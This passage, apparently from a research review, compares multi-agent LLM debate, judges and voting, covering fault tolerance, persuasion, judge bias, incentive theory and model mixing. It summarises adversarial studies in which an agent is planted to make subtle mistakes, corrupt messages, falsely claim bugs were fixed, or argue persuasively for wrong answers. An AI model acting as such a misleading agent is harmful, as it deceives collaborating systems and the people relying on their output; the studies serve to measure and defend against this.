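| MMLU-Hard | 86.0 | 90.0 | 87.0 |

On MMLU-Hard, most of the answer changes that affected correctness were from wrong to right, and the debate beat both alternatives. The martingale model rules out this kind of drift towards the truth. But the four-point gain amounts to only four of the 100 questions, and debate did slightly worse on the other test. If strong models generally change their answers this rarely, discussion will have little opportunity to improve or worsen a vote.

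## Which design better withstands errors, bias and persuasion?

In most of the experiments so far, every agent was trying to give the right answer. A real system may include an agent that is broken, much weaker than the others, or deliberately misleading. A design can cope well with one kind of fault and badly with another, so there are three kinds of robustness to consider:

- robustness to error, when an agent makes mistakes but doesn't argue for them especially well
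- robustness to persuasion, when an agent argues convincingly for a wrong answer
- robustness to bias, when whoever decides favours answers for irrelevant reasons, such as their length or order

In a peer group, a mistaken agent casts a wrong vote, and other agents may copy its mistake. The wrong vote alone can lower accuracy a lot. If three independent agents are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. If one of them is always wrong and there are only two possible answers, the vote is right only when both of the others are, which happens 49% of the time.

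With two debaters and a judge, the judge can reject one debater's mistake if the other has the right answer. If the judge picks correctly in 70% of disagreements, having one debater who is always wrong also lowers accuracy from 78.4% to 49%. With a judge who is right in 90% of disagreements, accuracy with the faulty debater would be 63%. If the judge is the faulty agent instead and picks the wrong answer whenever the debaters disagree, the system is still right when both debaters are, which is again 49% of the time. So in a group of three, a bad judge does no more harm than a bad voter, as long as it can only choose between the debaters' answers. A bad judge that can write its own answer could be wrong every time.

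### One faulty agent in six systems

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) planted one faulty agent in each of six existing systems, two for each of three structures. In a linear system, each agent passes its work to the next. In a flat system, agents exchange messages in both directions and none is in charge. In a hierarchical system, a higher-level agent oversees others that talk among themselves. Liang's judged debate was one of the hierarchical systems, and its faulty agent was always a debater rather than the judge.

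The researchers introduced faults in two ways. They either rewrote an agent's instructions so that it made mistakes that were hard to notice, or left the agent alone and corrupted about a fifth of the lines or sentences in each of its messages. The other agents didn't know that anything was wrong. The tasks were programming, arithmetic puzzles with hidden traps, translation, and comparing chatbot responses, all scored from 0 to 100. These are the average scores:

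| Model and fault | Linear | Flat | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no fault | 55.6 | 54.4 | 53.0 |
| GPT-3.5, faulty instructions | 38.2 | 43.9 | 46.6 |
| GPT-3.5, corrupted messages | 38.3 | 40.3 | 48.1 |
| GPT-4o, no fault | 67.2 | 67.5 | 67.8 |
| GPT-4o, faulty instructions | 30.1 | 56.9 | 60.8 |
| GPT-4o, corrupted messages | 44.1 | 60.5 | 64.0 |
| Average loss, in points | 23.7 | 10.5 | 5.5 |

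The hierarchical systems' scores fell least with both models and both kinds of fault. The same was true with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, where faulty instructions lowered their scores by 9.2 points, compared with 37.8 for the flat systems.

This result supports having more than one attempt at an answer at least as much as it supports having a judge, because neither of the flat systems is a peer debate. In Camel, one agent gives instructions and the other carries them out. In SPP, a single model plays several characters. If the agent that writes the code is faulty, the group may have no independent attempt to compare it with. Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchical systems' advantage to the higher-level agent seeing several versions of the answer, but a peer debate among three agents also produces several versions.

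The results for individual systems point the same way. With GPT-3.5 and corrupted messages, the programming scores were:

| System | Structure | No fault | Corrupted messages | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-collaboration | Linear | 76.2 | 40.9 | 35.3 |
| MetaGPT | Linear | 50.0 | 26.8 | 23.2 |
| Camel | Flat | 62.2 | 29.3 | 32.9 |
| SPP | Flat | 65.2 | 34.8 | 30.4 |
| AgentVerse | Hierarchical | 72.6 | 49.4 | 23.2 |
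| Liang's judged debate | Hierarchical | 62.2 | 53.7 | 8.5 |

AgentVerse has a hierarchy too, but it lost as many points as MetaGPT, which is linear. Only the judged debate stands out, losing 14.8 points even when 60% of the lines in every message were corrupted, while Camel lost 51.8. A second debater with its own answer and a judge to choose between the two seem to protect well against a faulty debater, but we can't tell how much of that protection comes from the judge.

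An additional experiment came closer to comparing peers with a central agent. Four GPT-3.5 agents worked on the arithmetic puzzles, either all exchanging answers as peers or with one leader coordinating the other three. Accuracy in the group with a leader fell from 36% to 30% with faulty instructions and to 28% with corrupted messages. The peers' accuracy fell from 28% to 20% and 16%. With only 50 puzzles, these drops amount to three and four correct answers for the group with a leader, and four and six for the peers. A difference of one or two puzzles is weak support for Huang and colleagues' claim that a leader stops errors from spreading.

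They also tested two defences, one central and one shared among the agents. The central defence was an inspector, an extra agent that read every message and corrected it. The shared defence told the existing agents to challenge the work they received. The table shows how well each protected Self-collaboration, a team of three agents that scored 76.2% on the programming task without faults:

| Defence | Faulty instructions | Corrupted messages |
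|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Agents challenge each other | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| Inspector | 74.4 | 67.7 |
| Both | 75.0 | 73.8 |

Each defence recovered most of the loss, and neither was better against both kinds of fault. The original agents could evidently find many of the mistakes but didn't look for them until instructed to.

Sometimes an added error even helped. In one case, the researchers added a mistake to a program Camel was writing that already contained one. The second agent noticed the new mistake and asked for a correction, and the first agent fixed both. But in all six systems, agents could overlook a bug if the faulty agent's comment in the code claimed that someone had already fixed it, even though they could have checked the claim.

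### Errors in teams that divide the work

Kim and colleagues estimated that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 in teams of independent agents, 7.8 in decentralised teams and 4.4 in centralised ones, compared with 1.0 for a single agent. The teams carried out tasks such as financial research and software repair, rather than debating the answer to a question. Members of the decentralised teams did discuss their work in rounds, but they also used tools and acted over many steps, so an early mistake could spoil everything that followed.

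The factors estimate how much extra work coordination failures created, based on the tokens in each run's log, so 17.2 doesn't mean that independent teams got 17 times as many tasks wrong. When Kim and colleagues compared failure rates, they found that teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. The independent teams also had unusually little protection against errors, because their final step joined the agents' outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. The 17.2 figure therefore can't be applied to self-consistency.

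Centralised teams made somewhat fewer mistakes of certain kinds. Their rate of contradictions was 9.1%, against 11.5% for decentralised teams, and their rate of failing to use earlier information was 8.3%, against 11.2%. Both had the same rate of accumulated numerical errors. But centralised teams were not more successful overall. They completed 46.3% of tasks, compared with 47.7% for decentralised teams and 46.6% for a single agent.

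Kim and colleagues used one error factor per design for all tasks, so these factors can't show how errors vary from task to task. The success rates, rounded here to whole percentages, do vary a great deal:

| Task | One agent | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 61 | 63 |
| Web research | 32 | 21 | 35 | 32 |
| Office tasks | 63 | 56 | 66 | 62 |
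| Software repair | 52 | 44 | 49 | 51 |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 33 | 28 |

The software results come from only 20 problems per model and design, so small differences there mean little. Overall, the task mattered more than whether a team had a central agent. Financial analysis divides easily, since one agent can read company filings while another follows the news. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before, and a single agent could make an object by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting it. The teams split this into separate jobs and used much of their token budget on coordination, even when a central agent checked the work.

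### An agent that argues for a wrong answer

A persuasive agent is more dangerous to a peer group than one that is only mistaken, because it can change other agents' votes. *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested this in debates among three agents, one of which argued for a wrong answer. The group's accuracy fell by between 10% and almost 40%. GPT-4o was the most resistant of the five models tested. Adding agents or rounds gave little protection. All five models are now old, so the size of the effect is mainly of historical interest.

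Part of the loss comes from the misleading agent's own wrong vote, as in the example where accuracy falls from 78.4% to 49% without any persuasion. That vote is already counted in the first round, so the change from the first round to the last is a better measure of persuasion. Persuasion did serious damage to the weaker models, GPT-3.5 and the three open models, where the vote's accuracy fell by a further 9 to 30 points over the debate. It did little damage to GPT-4o, the strongest model, where the change ranged from a loss of six points to a gain of nine, depending on the set of questions, and the other agents agreed with the misleading agent less at the end than at the beginning.

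Sajjadi Mohammadabadi offers a simple model of how such damage builds up in a peer group. Let $p_t$ be the share of agents that are right before a round. In each round, a wrong agent becomes right with probability $a$, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability $b$. The expected change is then

$$p_{t+1} - p_t = (1-p_t)\,a - p_t\,b$$

which is negative whenever $p_t$ is above

$$p^* = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

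If $a$ is 20% and $b$ is 10%, then $p^*$ is 67%, and a group that starts with 80% of its agents right falls to 76% after one round. If a persuasive agent doubles $b$ to 20%, $p^*$ drops to 50%, and the same group falls to 68% after one round.

In the model, an agent is equally easy to persuade however many of its peers are right. Hao's experiments showed that real agents are much more sensitive to how many of their peers hold an answer. A lone dissenter in a larger group should therefore do less damage than the formula predicts, though the wrong answers in those experiments did not come from an agent trying to mislead.

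In a judged debate, a persuasive agent has to convince only the judge, but the judge normally also hears an opponent's reply. Debaters arguing for wrong answers still sometimes won in both Khan's and Kenton's experiments. Neither experiment included a peer group, and Amayuelas and colleagues did not include a judge, so we can't tell from these studies which design resists persuasion better.

### Bias in whoever decides

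A judge's bias directly affects the final answer. A vote can cancel biases that differ between voters but not a bias they all share, and copies of one model will share most of their biases.

In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied bias in models that compare two chatbot responses and choose the better one. They tried two ways of adding agents. In the first, a judge gives a verdict, debates it with a critic whose prompt encourages disagreement, and then makes the final decision. In the second, several models give independent verdicts, and a "meta-judge" reads them all before picking one or writing its own. One model makes the final decision in both designs, so the experiment compares two ways of advising a judge and does not test a group of peers deciding without one.

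The researchers measured bias by getting each verdict twice, the second time after a change that ideally would not affect the verdict. They swapped the order of the responses, made one response longer without improving it, claimed that most people preferred one response, or asked the model to work through the task before judging. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that stayed the same when DeepSeek-V3 was the judge. Its critic was another copy of DeepSeek-V3, and the meta-judge wrote its own verdict after reading verdicts from four models.

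| Change | Judge alone | Debate, one round | Debate, three rounds | Meta-judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order swapped | 82.1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 82.5 |
| One response lengthened | 74.6 | 68.7 | 70.4 | 76.5 |
| Claim about what most people prefer | 74.8 | 72.1 | 71.9 | 73.3 |
| Reasoning first | 88.3 | 75.8 | 71.7 | 87.3 |

Ma and colleagues found that one round of debate made verdicts less consistent for every pair of judge and critic they tested, and later rounds mostly did not reverse this. Meta-judges were usually within about two points of a judge working alone.

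Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias, but their measure can't separate bias from ordinary unreliability. If repeating the same debate sometimes changes the verdict, the consistency score will fall even if the judge has no preference for long or early responses. A critic that looks for reasons to disagree is likely to make verdicts vary in this way. To measure bias alone, they would need to subtract the share of verdicts that change when the debate is repeated. The results do show that a judge that argues with one critic is less dependable than one that reads several independent opinions.

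A debating judge also seems to depend heavily on how biased its critic is. After three rounds with a critic modified to ignore the order of the responses, GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict 83.1% of the time when that order was swapped, compared with 79.3% when it judged alone and 64.8% when it debated with a copy of itself. Adding the modified model to a meta-judge's pool made little difference.

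*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested evaluators that debated as equals. The evaluators were small models, with at most 14 billion parameters, that saw the reference answer and decided whether another model's answer was correct. The best single evaluator, Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time. A majority vote among three evaluators added only 0.06 points. In the debates, three evaluators gave independent verdicts and then criticised one another for up to five rounds, with a majority vote if they still disagreed. Debate lowered accuracy in every configuration tested.

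Peer influence may not explain all of the loss. Phi-4, working alone, scored 89.55% when it had to answer within ten tokens and 87.17% when it could reason at length. When an evaluator can see the reference answer, any long discussion may create doubts about a simple comparison.

Laddha and colleagues also told the best evaluators to adopt different characters, such as a strict or a lenient marker. Their accuracy varied by no more than 0.55%. Instructions about how agreeable to be likewise had little effect on Yao's judges. This is reassuring only for similar tasks, because a reference answer leaves little room for leniency. Phi-4 ranked ninth among the evaluators when scoring the quality of conversations. A judge that reliably checks answers against a key may be much less reliable when it has to decide what a good answer looks like.

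### How much depends on the judge

Critics of judged debate call the judge a single point of failure, while defenders say the judge stops errors from spreading. Both can be true of the same system, and the size of the group affects which matters more. Suppose five agents face a question with two possible answers, and each is again right 70% of the time, independently of the others. All five can vote, or four can answer while the fifth acts as a judge and must choose one of their answers.

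| Faulty agent | Accuracy if all five vote | How often the judge must be right in disagreements to match the vote |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 79% |
| One that always answers wrongly | 65.2% | 67% |

A judge can be less accurate and still beat the vote when one agent is faulty, because the faulty agent takes a vote away from the right answer but doesn't stop a good judge from finding it. Lin's better selector, which chose correctly in 77% of the cases where only one team was right, would beat the vote when one agent is faulty, but not when all five are sound. The other selector, at 53%, would lose either way. These percentages come from a different kind of task, so they are only a rough guide, but they suggest that with one faulty agent, some real judges would beat the vote and others would not.

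If the judge is the faulty agent and picks a wrong answer whenever one is available, the system is right only when all four debaters are, which happens 24% of the time, compared with 49% for two debaters. A larger group gives a faulty judge more chances to find a wrong answer, but it reduces the effect of one faulty voter when the group decides by vote. The argument that a judge is a single point of failure is therefore weak for small groups and much stronger for large ones.

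We can learn less from the experiments about faulty judges than about faulty debaters. Huang and colleagues found that faults tend to do more harm in agents that direct others. In MetaGPT, the programming score was 22.0% with a faulty product manager and 26.8% with a faulty engineer. In AgentVerse, rewriting the instructions of the agent that solves the puzzles had already reduced accuracy to 16%, and a faulty critic lowered it to 14% and a faulty planner to 2%. But a judge that rules once, after the debate, can't mislead the debaters the way a planner can mislead the agents whose work it directs.

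A weak central agent seems to be less of a problem than a faulty one. When Kim and colleagues mixed stronger and weaker models in their web research teams, strong workers under a weak coordinator did better than weak workers under a strong one, with models from all three companies they tested. Liang and colleagues had likewise found that the debaters' model mattered more than the judge's. But mixing models was riskier with a coordinator. Centralised mixed teams scored an average of 12.6 points below teams made up only of the stronger model, while decentralised mixed teams scored 2.0 points above them. This was a preliminary test of 13 combinations, but it suggests that peers can make better use of a group with uneven abilities.

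The danger also depends on how often the central agent intervenes. A judge that rules only at the end can get the final answer wrong, but the debaters' answers remain in the transcript, where a person or another judge can still find the right one. A hub passes its mistakes to the other agents during the debate, and they may then repeat them as if they had reached the same conclusions independently.

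## Can better incentives, mixed models or selective use make debate pay?

In most of the debates so far, copies of one model were told to revise their answers or defend a side, and they debated every question in the test. Defenders of debate blame the poor results on these choices. They argue that debaters should try to inform each other rather than win or agree, run on different models so that they make different mistakes, and debate only the questions where debate is likely to help.

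### Winning, agreeing or informing

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, make the most detailed case for changing the debaters' incentives. (This is not the Chen of ReConcile.) They distinguish debates by what the agents are trying to achieve:

- In competitive debate, each agent tries to make the judge accept its assigned answer. Their examples include the designs of Liang and Khan.
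- In consensus-seeking debate, the agents try to agree. Their main example is Du's society of minds, although Du's prompts ask for an updated answer and don't ask for agreement.
- In collaborative debate, the agents try to tell the judge things about the truth that it doesn't know yet.

Their own collaborative design, ColMAD, has two debaters and a judge. The debaters first answer separately, and if they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, each defends one of the two answers over several rounds, and the judge reads the transcript and decides. The prompt tells debaters to propose checks that would settle the question, apply them to both sides, accept the opponent's good points, and name one way their own argument could fail. They also state their confidence and quote from the task, and software verifies the quotations, as in Khan's experiments.

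ColMAD is therefore still a centralised debate with opposing sides. If it works better than other designs, that is a reason to change the debaters' instructions, but not to remove the judge.

### Why debaters might tell the judge nothing

The theoretical argument starts from "cheap talk", a model that the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982. One party can send any message without penalty, and another party decides what to do. Suppose a car salesman praises every car. The buyer learns nothing from the praise and ignores what he says, so the salesman gains nothing by becoming honest. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium because the messages carry no information and neither party can do better by changing behaviour alone.

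Chen and colleagues apply this to a question with two possible answers and correct answer $Y$. Before the debate, the judge has $X_0$, the debaters' opening answers and reasoning. The debate adds messages $M$. Let $R(Z)$ be the lowest error rate any judge could achieve from $Z$, so $R(X_0)$ is the error rate of an ideal judge who does not read the debate.

In competitive debate, debater A wants to maximise the probability that the judge's decision $Y_J$ matches A's answer, and B wants the same for B's answer:

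$$u_A = P(Y_J = Y_A), \qquad u_B = P(Y_J = Y_B)$$

The first proposition is that the error rate of competitive debate, $V_{\text{cop}}$, is

$$V_{\text{cop}} = R(X_0)$$

Competition therefore doesn't guarantee improvement. An ideal judge can always ignore the debate, so it does no worse than $R(X_0)$. But the debaters may babble, which leaves the judge at $R(X_0)$.

In consensus-seeking debate, both agents want to maximise $P(Y_A = Y_B)$. Chen and colleagues assume that only the part of the discussion on which they agree, $\Phi_\cap(M)$, reaches the judge. The second proposition is

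$$R\big(X_0, \Phi_\cap(M)\big) \ge R(X_0, M)$$

An ideal judge can't gain from losing part of the transcript, and does worse if the missing disagreements would sometimes have changed the decision.

In collaborative debate, each agent's reward is the information that its message $m_i$ adds about the correct answer, given everything said before round $t$:

$$u_i = I\big(Y; m_i \mid X_0, M^{(t-1)}\big)$$

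The third proposition is that this can't do worse than competition:

$$V_{\text{col}} \le R(X_0) = V_{\text{cop}}$$

Putting the three together, Chen and colleagues rank collaboration first, consensus second and competition last.

### How the definitions favour collaboration

A debate can have several equilibria, some more informative than others. Chen and colleagues measure competition by its worst equilibrium and the other two designs by their best:

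$$V_{\text{cop}} = \min_J \max_{e} P(Y_J \ne Y), \qquad V_{\text{cos}},\, V_{\text{col}} = \min_J \min_{e} P(Y_J \ne Y)$$

Here $J$ is the judge's strategy and $e$ is an equilibrium between the debaters. If Chen and colleagues measured competition by its best equilibrium too, its error rate could also be below $R(X_0)$, and the proof would no longer put it last. They accept that competition is sometimes informative, and cite Khan's and Kenton's results as examples. Their first proposition shows that competition can fail, but doesn't show that it usually does.

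The result for collaboration also assumes most of what we want to know, because it supposes that debaters are rewarded for informing the judge. It isn't surprising that they then do so. In practice, ColMAD only asks them to inform the judge in a prompt. The proof that collaboration beats consensus treats the consensus transcript as a shortened version of the collaborative one, but agents that want to agree would probably write different messages from the start.

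Chen and colleagues also claim that collaboration is strictly better whenever the messages contain any information. This is too strong, because information reduces errors only if it sometimes changes the decision. Suppose a judge is 80% sure that the answer is yes, and a debate makes it either 90% or 70% sure, with equal probability. The judge says yes in both cases, so it is still wrong 20% of the time.

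The theory assumes an ideal judge, who can ignore the debaters, so it can't explain why competition would do harm. Chen and colleagues suggest that real judges are misled by fabricated evidence and overconfident claims, which they found more often in the competitive transcripts.

### Finding errors in GPT-4's answers

The main experiment used RealMistake, a set of responses written by other models. The debaters had to decide whether each response contained an error. The experiment covered three tasks, with 140 GPT-4 responses each: maths problems written to a specification, claims checked against evidence, and judgements about whether a question can be answered.

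Chen and colleagues focused on the F2 score, which is the case $\beta = 2$ of

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\beta^2\,\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Recall is the share of faulty responses that the system flags, and precision is the share of flagged responses that are faulty. F2 gives more weight to recall. The table shows average F2 over the three tasks. The first model in each pair also judges the competitive and collaborative debates.

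| Pair | Better model alone | Vote | Competitive | Consensus | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1-70B | 82.2 | 81.5 | 56.4 | 85.0 | 86.3 |
| Llama 3.1-70B, GPT-4o-mini | 82.2 | 81.5 | 80.2 | 85.5 | 86.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Small | 82.2 | 70.1 | 34.0 | 75.0 | 79.2 |
| Llama 3.1-70B, Mistral Small | 81.7 | 69.1 | 63.6 | 78.6 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1 | 82.2 | 79.2 | 24.9 | 79.2 | 82.1 |
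| Llama 3.1-70B, DeepSeek-R1 | 81.7 | 79.0 | 57.0 | 81.6 | 84.7 |

Collaboration scored highest of the debate designs for every pair. It was much less sensitive to the choice of judge than competition, as the first two rows show. Chen and colleagues repeated the first four pairs ten times with random sampling, and collaboration beat consensus by 0.6 to 2.6 points. Collaboration beat the better single model by 2.6 and 2.1 points when GPT-4o-mini debated Llama, but fell 1.5 points below it when GPT-4o-mini debated the weaker Mistral.

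Collaborative debate did not help when the debaters and judge were copies of the same model. Two GPT-4o-mini debaters with a GPT-4o-mini judge averaged 80.9, against 82.2 for GPT-4o-mini alone.

However, F2 is a poor measure of whether debate improves judgement on this benchmark. About 62% of the responses contain an error, so a program that flagged every response would score about 89, higher than any method in the table. A method can therefore raise its F2 score by flagging more responses, without getting better at recognising errors.

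The published scores let us work out what happened on the maths task, where 87 of the 140 responses were faulty. Chen and colleagues also report F1, which weights precision and recall equally, and only one set of counts fits both scores. These are the counts for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1:

| Method | Errors caught, of 87 | Sound responses flagged, of 53 | Correct decisions | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
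| GPT-4o-mini alone | 85 | 44 | 67% | 89.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 74 | 15 | 80% | 84.7 |
| Competitive debate | 30 | 4 | 56% | 39.3 |
| Consensus debate | 83 | 29 | 76% | 90.2 |
| Collaborative debate | 84 | 32 | 75% | 90.5 |
| Flagging everything | 87 | 53 | 62% | 89.1 |

DeepSeek-R1 alone made the most correct decisions, but its F2 score was lower than flagging everything would get. Collaborative debate had the highest F2 score but made seven more mistakes than DeepSeek-R1. Competition was still the worst design, but its result looks less bad as 56% correct decisions than as an F2 score of 39.

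Most of GPT-4o-mini and Llama's gain from collaboration came from the answerability task. Collaboration decided 89 of the 140 cases correctly, compared with 82 for each model alone and 88 for consensus debate. Flagging every case would have got 87 right. These results support avoiding competitive prompts much more strongly than choosing collaboration over consensus.

### The comparison at equal cost

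Chen and colleagues also gave the alternatives as much compute as ColMAD. At about 14,700 tokens per response, ColMAD beat a vote among 14 samples from GPT-4o-mini alone or Llama alone. A vote that combined samples from both models levelled off at an F2 score of about 82, even with 28 model calls.

The remaining problem is again the F2 score, which rewards flagging a response at a much lower level of suspicion than a majority vote requires. A fairer vote would flag a response when, say, a third of the samples found an error. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether discussion made ColMAD more accurate or only more likely to flag responses.

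On GSM8K, which is scored by ordinary accuracy, the advantage disappeared. With a budget of 16 model calls, ColMAD with two small models scored 90.6%, and self-consistency with the better of the two scored 90.8%. ColMAD solved six of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, a difficult maths competition, and self-consistency solved four. With smaller budgets, ColMAD solved three and self-consistency still solved four.

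The most striking result came from a safety test, in which harmful requests succeeded at most 0.3% of the time against ColMAD, compared with 10% to 32% against the single models. But a system that refused every request would score 0%, so we would also need to know how ColMAD treats harmless requests.

Chen and colleagues suggest using training to reward debaters for being informative, which goes further than instructing them in a prompt. *Learning from Self-Debate* provides some early evidence that training helps. A mixed team of five small models with ordinary reasoning training averaged 52.4% after debate, while the best team containing models trained for debate averaged 56.9%. That team also used two copies of the larger Qwen3-4B in place of two copies of Qwen2.5-3B, so part of the gain may come from using better models. A team that kept both kinds of model and had all five agents trained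 for debate gained 5.0 points in accuracy during the debate.

### Models that make different mistakes

Using different models should help, since copies of the same model share many of their mistakes. To measure how much two different models could gain, Chen and colleagues imagined a perfect judge who picks the right answer whenever either model has it. If one model makes 40 mistakes, the other makes 50, and they share 20, the judge makes only those 20, half as many as the better model. Across their pairs of models and tasks, the perfect judge removed 18% to 77% of the better model's mistakes.

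These figures are less encouraging than they look, because the questions have only two possible answers. Random guessing would correctly answer about half of the questions a model gets wrong, so pairing the model with a coin flip and a perfect judge would remove about 50% of its errors. The figures show how much a perfect judge could gain from disagreements, but not whether a real judge could tell which answer is right.

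Zhang and colleagues, who found little benefit from five debate methods in a broad comparison, propose mixing models as a remedy. Their variant, Heter-MAD, draws a model at random from a pool each time an agent writes a response. It can be added to any existing debate design, and they report gains for every design they tried.

But mixing models can raise accuracy without any useful discussion. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and another 80%. Replacing half the weaker model's responses with the stronger model's raises the average accuracy to 70% before any discussion. To show that discussion helps, a mixed debate has to beat both the stronger model alone and a vote among the same models.

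*Beyond Symmetric Agents* includes the second of these tests, which used 80 teams of three different small models. It compared three rounds of debate with a vote among nine independent answers, three from each model. Debate averaged 88.4% and the vote 89.4%, a difference of 1.04 points (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 1.61). Debate beat the vote in only 83 of 320 comparisons, each covering one team on one task. Teams with stronger members did better, but more varied teams did not.

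Teams of different models overturned 63.7% of the majorities that were wrong in the first round, compared with 42.9% for teams of copies of one model. Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange, which raised accuracy from 84.6% to 87.2% in a test with ten mixed teams. So different models do correct one another, but a vote among more samples improves accuracy at least as much without requiring models to read one another's answers.

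The other evidence on mixing is similar. In *M3MAD-Bench*, most mixed teams of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored between the best and worst teams made of copies of one model. Yao's mixed pairs without a judge did worse than their better model alone. But Lin's Agora-Opt, which debates with two different models, did better than either of its teams alone.

Giving copies of one model different personas is an even weaker substitute for using different models. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* found that three nearly identical personas lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on GSM8K and 7.3 on CommonsenseQA compared with a debate without personas. More varied personas lowered it less, so the personas themselves seem to be the main problem. Varying the sampling temperature between agents made no measurable difference to a vote.

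### Choosing a model for each role

Random mixing ignores the possibility that one model is a better critic and another a better judge. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Role Assignment for Multi-Agent Debate*, choose a model for each role separately on every question. (The two Zhangs are different people.) Each model first writes a sample response, called a proposal, for every role. All the models then score every proposal, including their own, on how well it answers the question and performs the role. If $S_{i,j}^{(k)}$ is the score that model $k$ gives model $j$ for role $i$, the average over $m$ models is

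$$\bar{S}_{i,j} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} S_{i,j}^{(k)}$$

The model with the highest average gets the role, and one model can get several. Only then does the debate begin.

They tested this on 448 graduate-level science questions from GPQA, using Claude 3.5, Amazon's Nova Premier and Mistral's Pixtral Large. The two debate designs were Liang's and DMAD, which gives each agent a different method of reasoning.

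| Models in the roles | Liang's debate | DMAD |
|---|---|---|
| Pixtral in all | 44.6% | 50.5% |
| Nova in all | 52.5% | 54.5% |
| Claude in all | 54.2% | 58.9% |
| Random, average of three assignments | 52.8% | 57.4% |
| Chosen for each question | 59.2% | 66.3% |

Assigning models at random did worse on average than using Claude for everything, which suggests that mixing models is not enough. Choosing the models beat all-Claude by 4.9 and 7.4 points. Choosing models for each question can beat the strongest model, so access to that model alone doesn't explain the gain.

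Discussion may not explain the improvement either. With three models and three roles, the method produces nine proposals and 27 scores before the debate starts. The reviewers look for correct reasoning, so they are already selecting answers. In one example, they rejected a proposal for the affirmative side because it contained a mistake and chose a correct one, and the debate then ended with the right answer. The best control would be to skip the debate and take the answer from the highest-scoring proposal. If that did as well, the improvement would come from how the proposals are selected.

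### Predicting when a debate will help

Most questions don't need a debate. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, *iMAD* found that Liang's judged debate corrected the single agent's answer on 4.9% to 19.1% of questions, depending on the dataset, and replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 3.4% to 14.0%. On the rest, the debate didn't change whether the answer was right.

iMAD tries to predict which questions are worth debating from a single response. The model answers the question, argues against its own answer, and then makes a final choice, with confidence scores for both arguments. Software extracts 41 features from the text, such as the number of hedging words like "maybe", the reading difficulty and the type of question. A small neural network combines them into a score between 0 and 1. If the score is below 0.7, the system starts a debate, and otherwise it keeps the answer.

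The network was trained on two datasets that were not in the evaluation. Its training labels recorded only whether the single agent was right, so it had no direct examples of when a debate would correct the agent, which is what it was meant to predict. Its designers hoped that signs of hesitation would identify errors that a debate could fix.

| Dataset | One agent | Self-consistency | Always debate | iMAD | Questions debated | Tokens: always debate | Tokens: iMAD |
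|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 76.6% | 77.3% | 81.9% | 82.0% | 13.5% | 4,034 | 1,300 |
| MMLU | 86.8% | 88.2% | 89.5% | 89.2% | 7.5% | 3,348 | 1,010 |
| GSM8K | 71.3% | 74.5% | 76.4% | 84.8% | 21.9% | 3,446 | 1,025 |
| OKVQA | 88.3% | 89.2% | 89.8% | 90.3% | 4.4% | 7,803 | 2,601 |
| VQA-v2 | 77.5% | 77.6% | 81.0% | 81.3% | 7.2% | 8,796 | 3,489 |
| ScienceQA | 86.0% | 86.2% | 89.4% | 90.8% | 10.1% | 6,777 | 2,893 |

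The last three datasets include questions about images. iMAD used 57% to 70% fewer tokens than debating every question, and was at least as accurate on five of the six datasets. The advertised 92% saving comes from a comparison with a debate among five agents, which uses far more tokens. iMAD also beat DOWN, a simpler system that starts a debate when the model's reported confidence is low, by about four points on average.

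The GSM8K result shows how debating only selected questions can beat debating all of them. Debating every question would have corrected 19.1% of the answers but turned another 14.0% from right to wrong. iMAD kept most of the corrections (16.2%) and few of the new errors (2.7%). But Gemini's starting score of 71.3% is strangely low for school maths problems, since the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B scored 87.1% in Choi's experiments. If some of Gemini's wrong answers came from formatting errors or unfinished responses, the debates may have fixed those instead of mistakes in reasoning. The gains on the other datasets, between 2.0 and 5.4 points, are a better guide to how much iMAD helps.

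The comparison with self-consistency is also doubtful. iMAD's default sampling temperature was zero, which makes repeated samples from one model almost identical. If self-consistency used that setting, voting would have added very little. The results also do not show that the flagged questions needed a debate, since a vote among varied samples or a longer attempt by the same model might have corrected the answers.

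### Disagreement shows where there is little to lose

An alternative is to start a debate only when independent answers disagree. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* tested this with Llama 3.1-8B and Ministral 3 8B. For each question, it compared a single answer, a vote among three samples, and a debate between two agents with a moderator. Each method had a limit of 960 output tokens, but the debate usually used far more tokens than the vote.

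| Questions and model | One answer | Vote | Debate | Best method for each question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, Llama | 39.7% | 40.3% | 43.7% | 57.7% |
| MuSiQue, Ministral | 48.3% | 49.0% | 47.0% | 62.7% |
| GSM8K, Llama | 81.3% | 83.3% | 60.7% | 90.7% |
| GSM8K, Ministral | 90.7% | 74.7% | 79.3% | 95.3% |

The last column shows the score if someone always knew which method would be right. On MuSiQue, that score is about 14 points higher than the best single method's. Some of that gain is luck, because perfectly choosing between two runs of the same method would also beat either run.

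The study measured disagreement with entropy:

$$H = -\sum_a p_a \log_2 p_a$$

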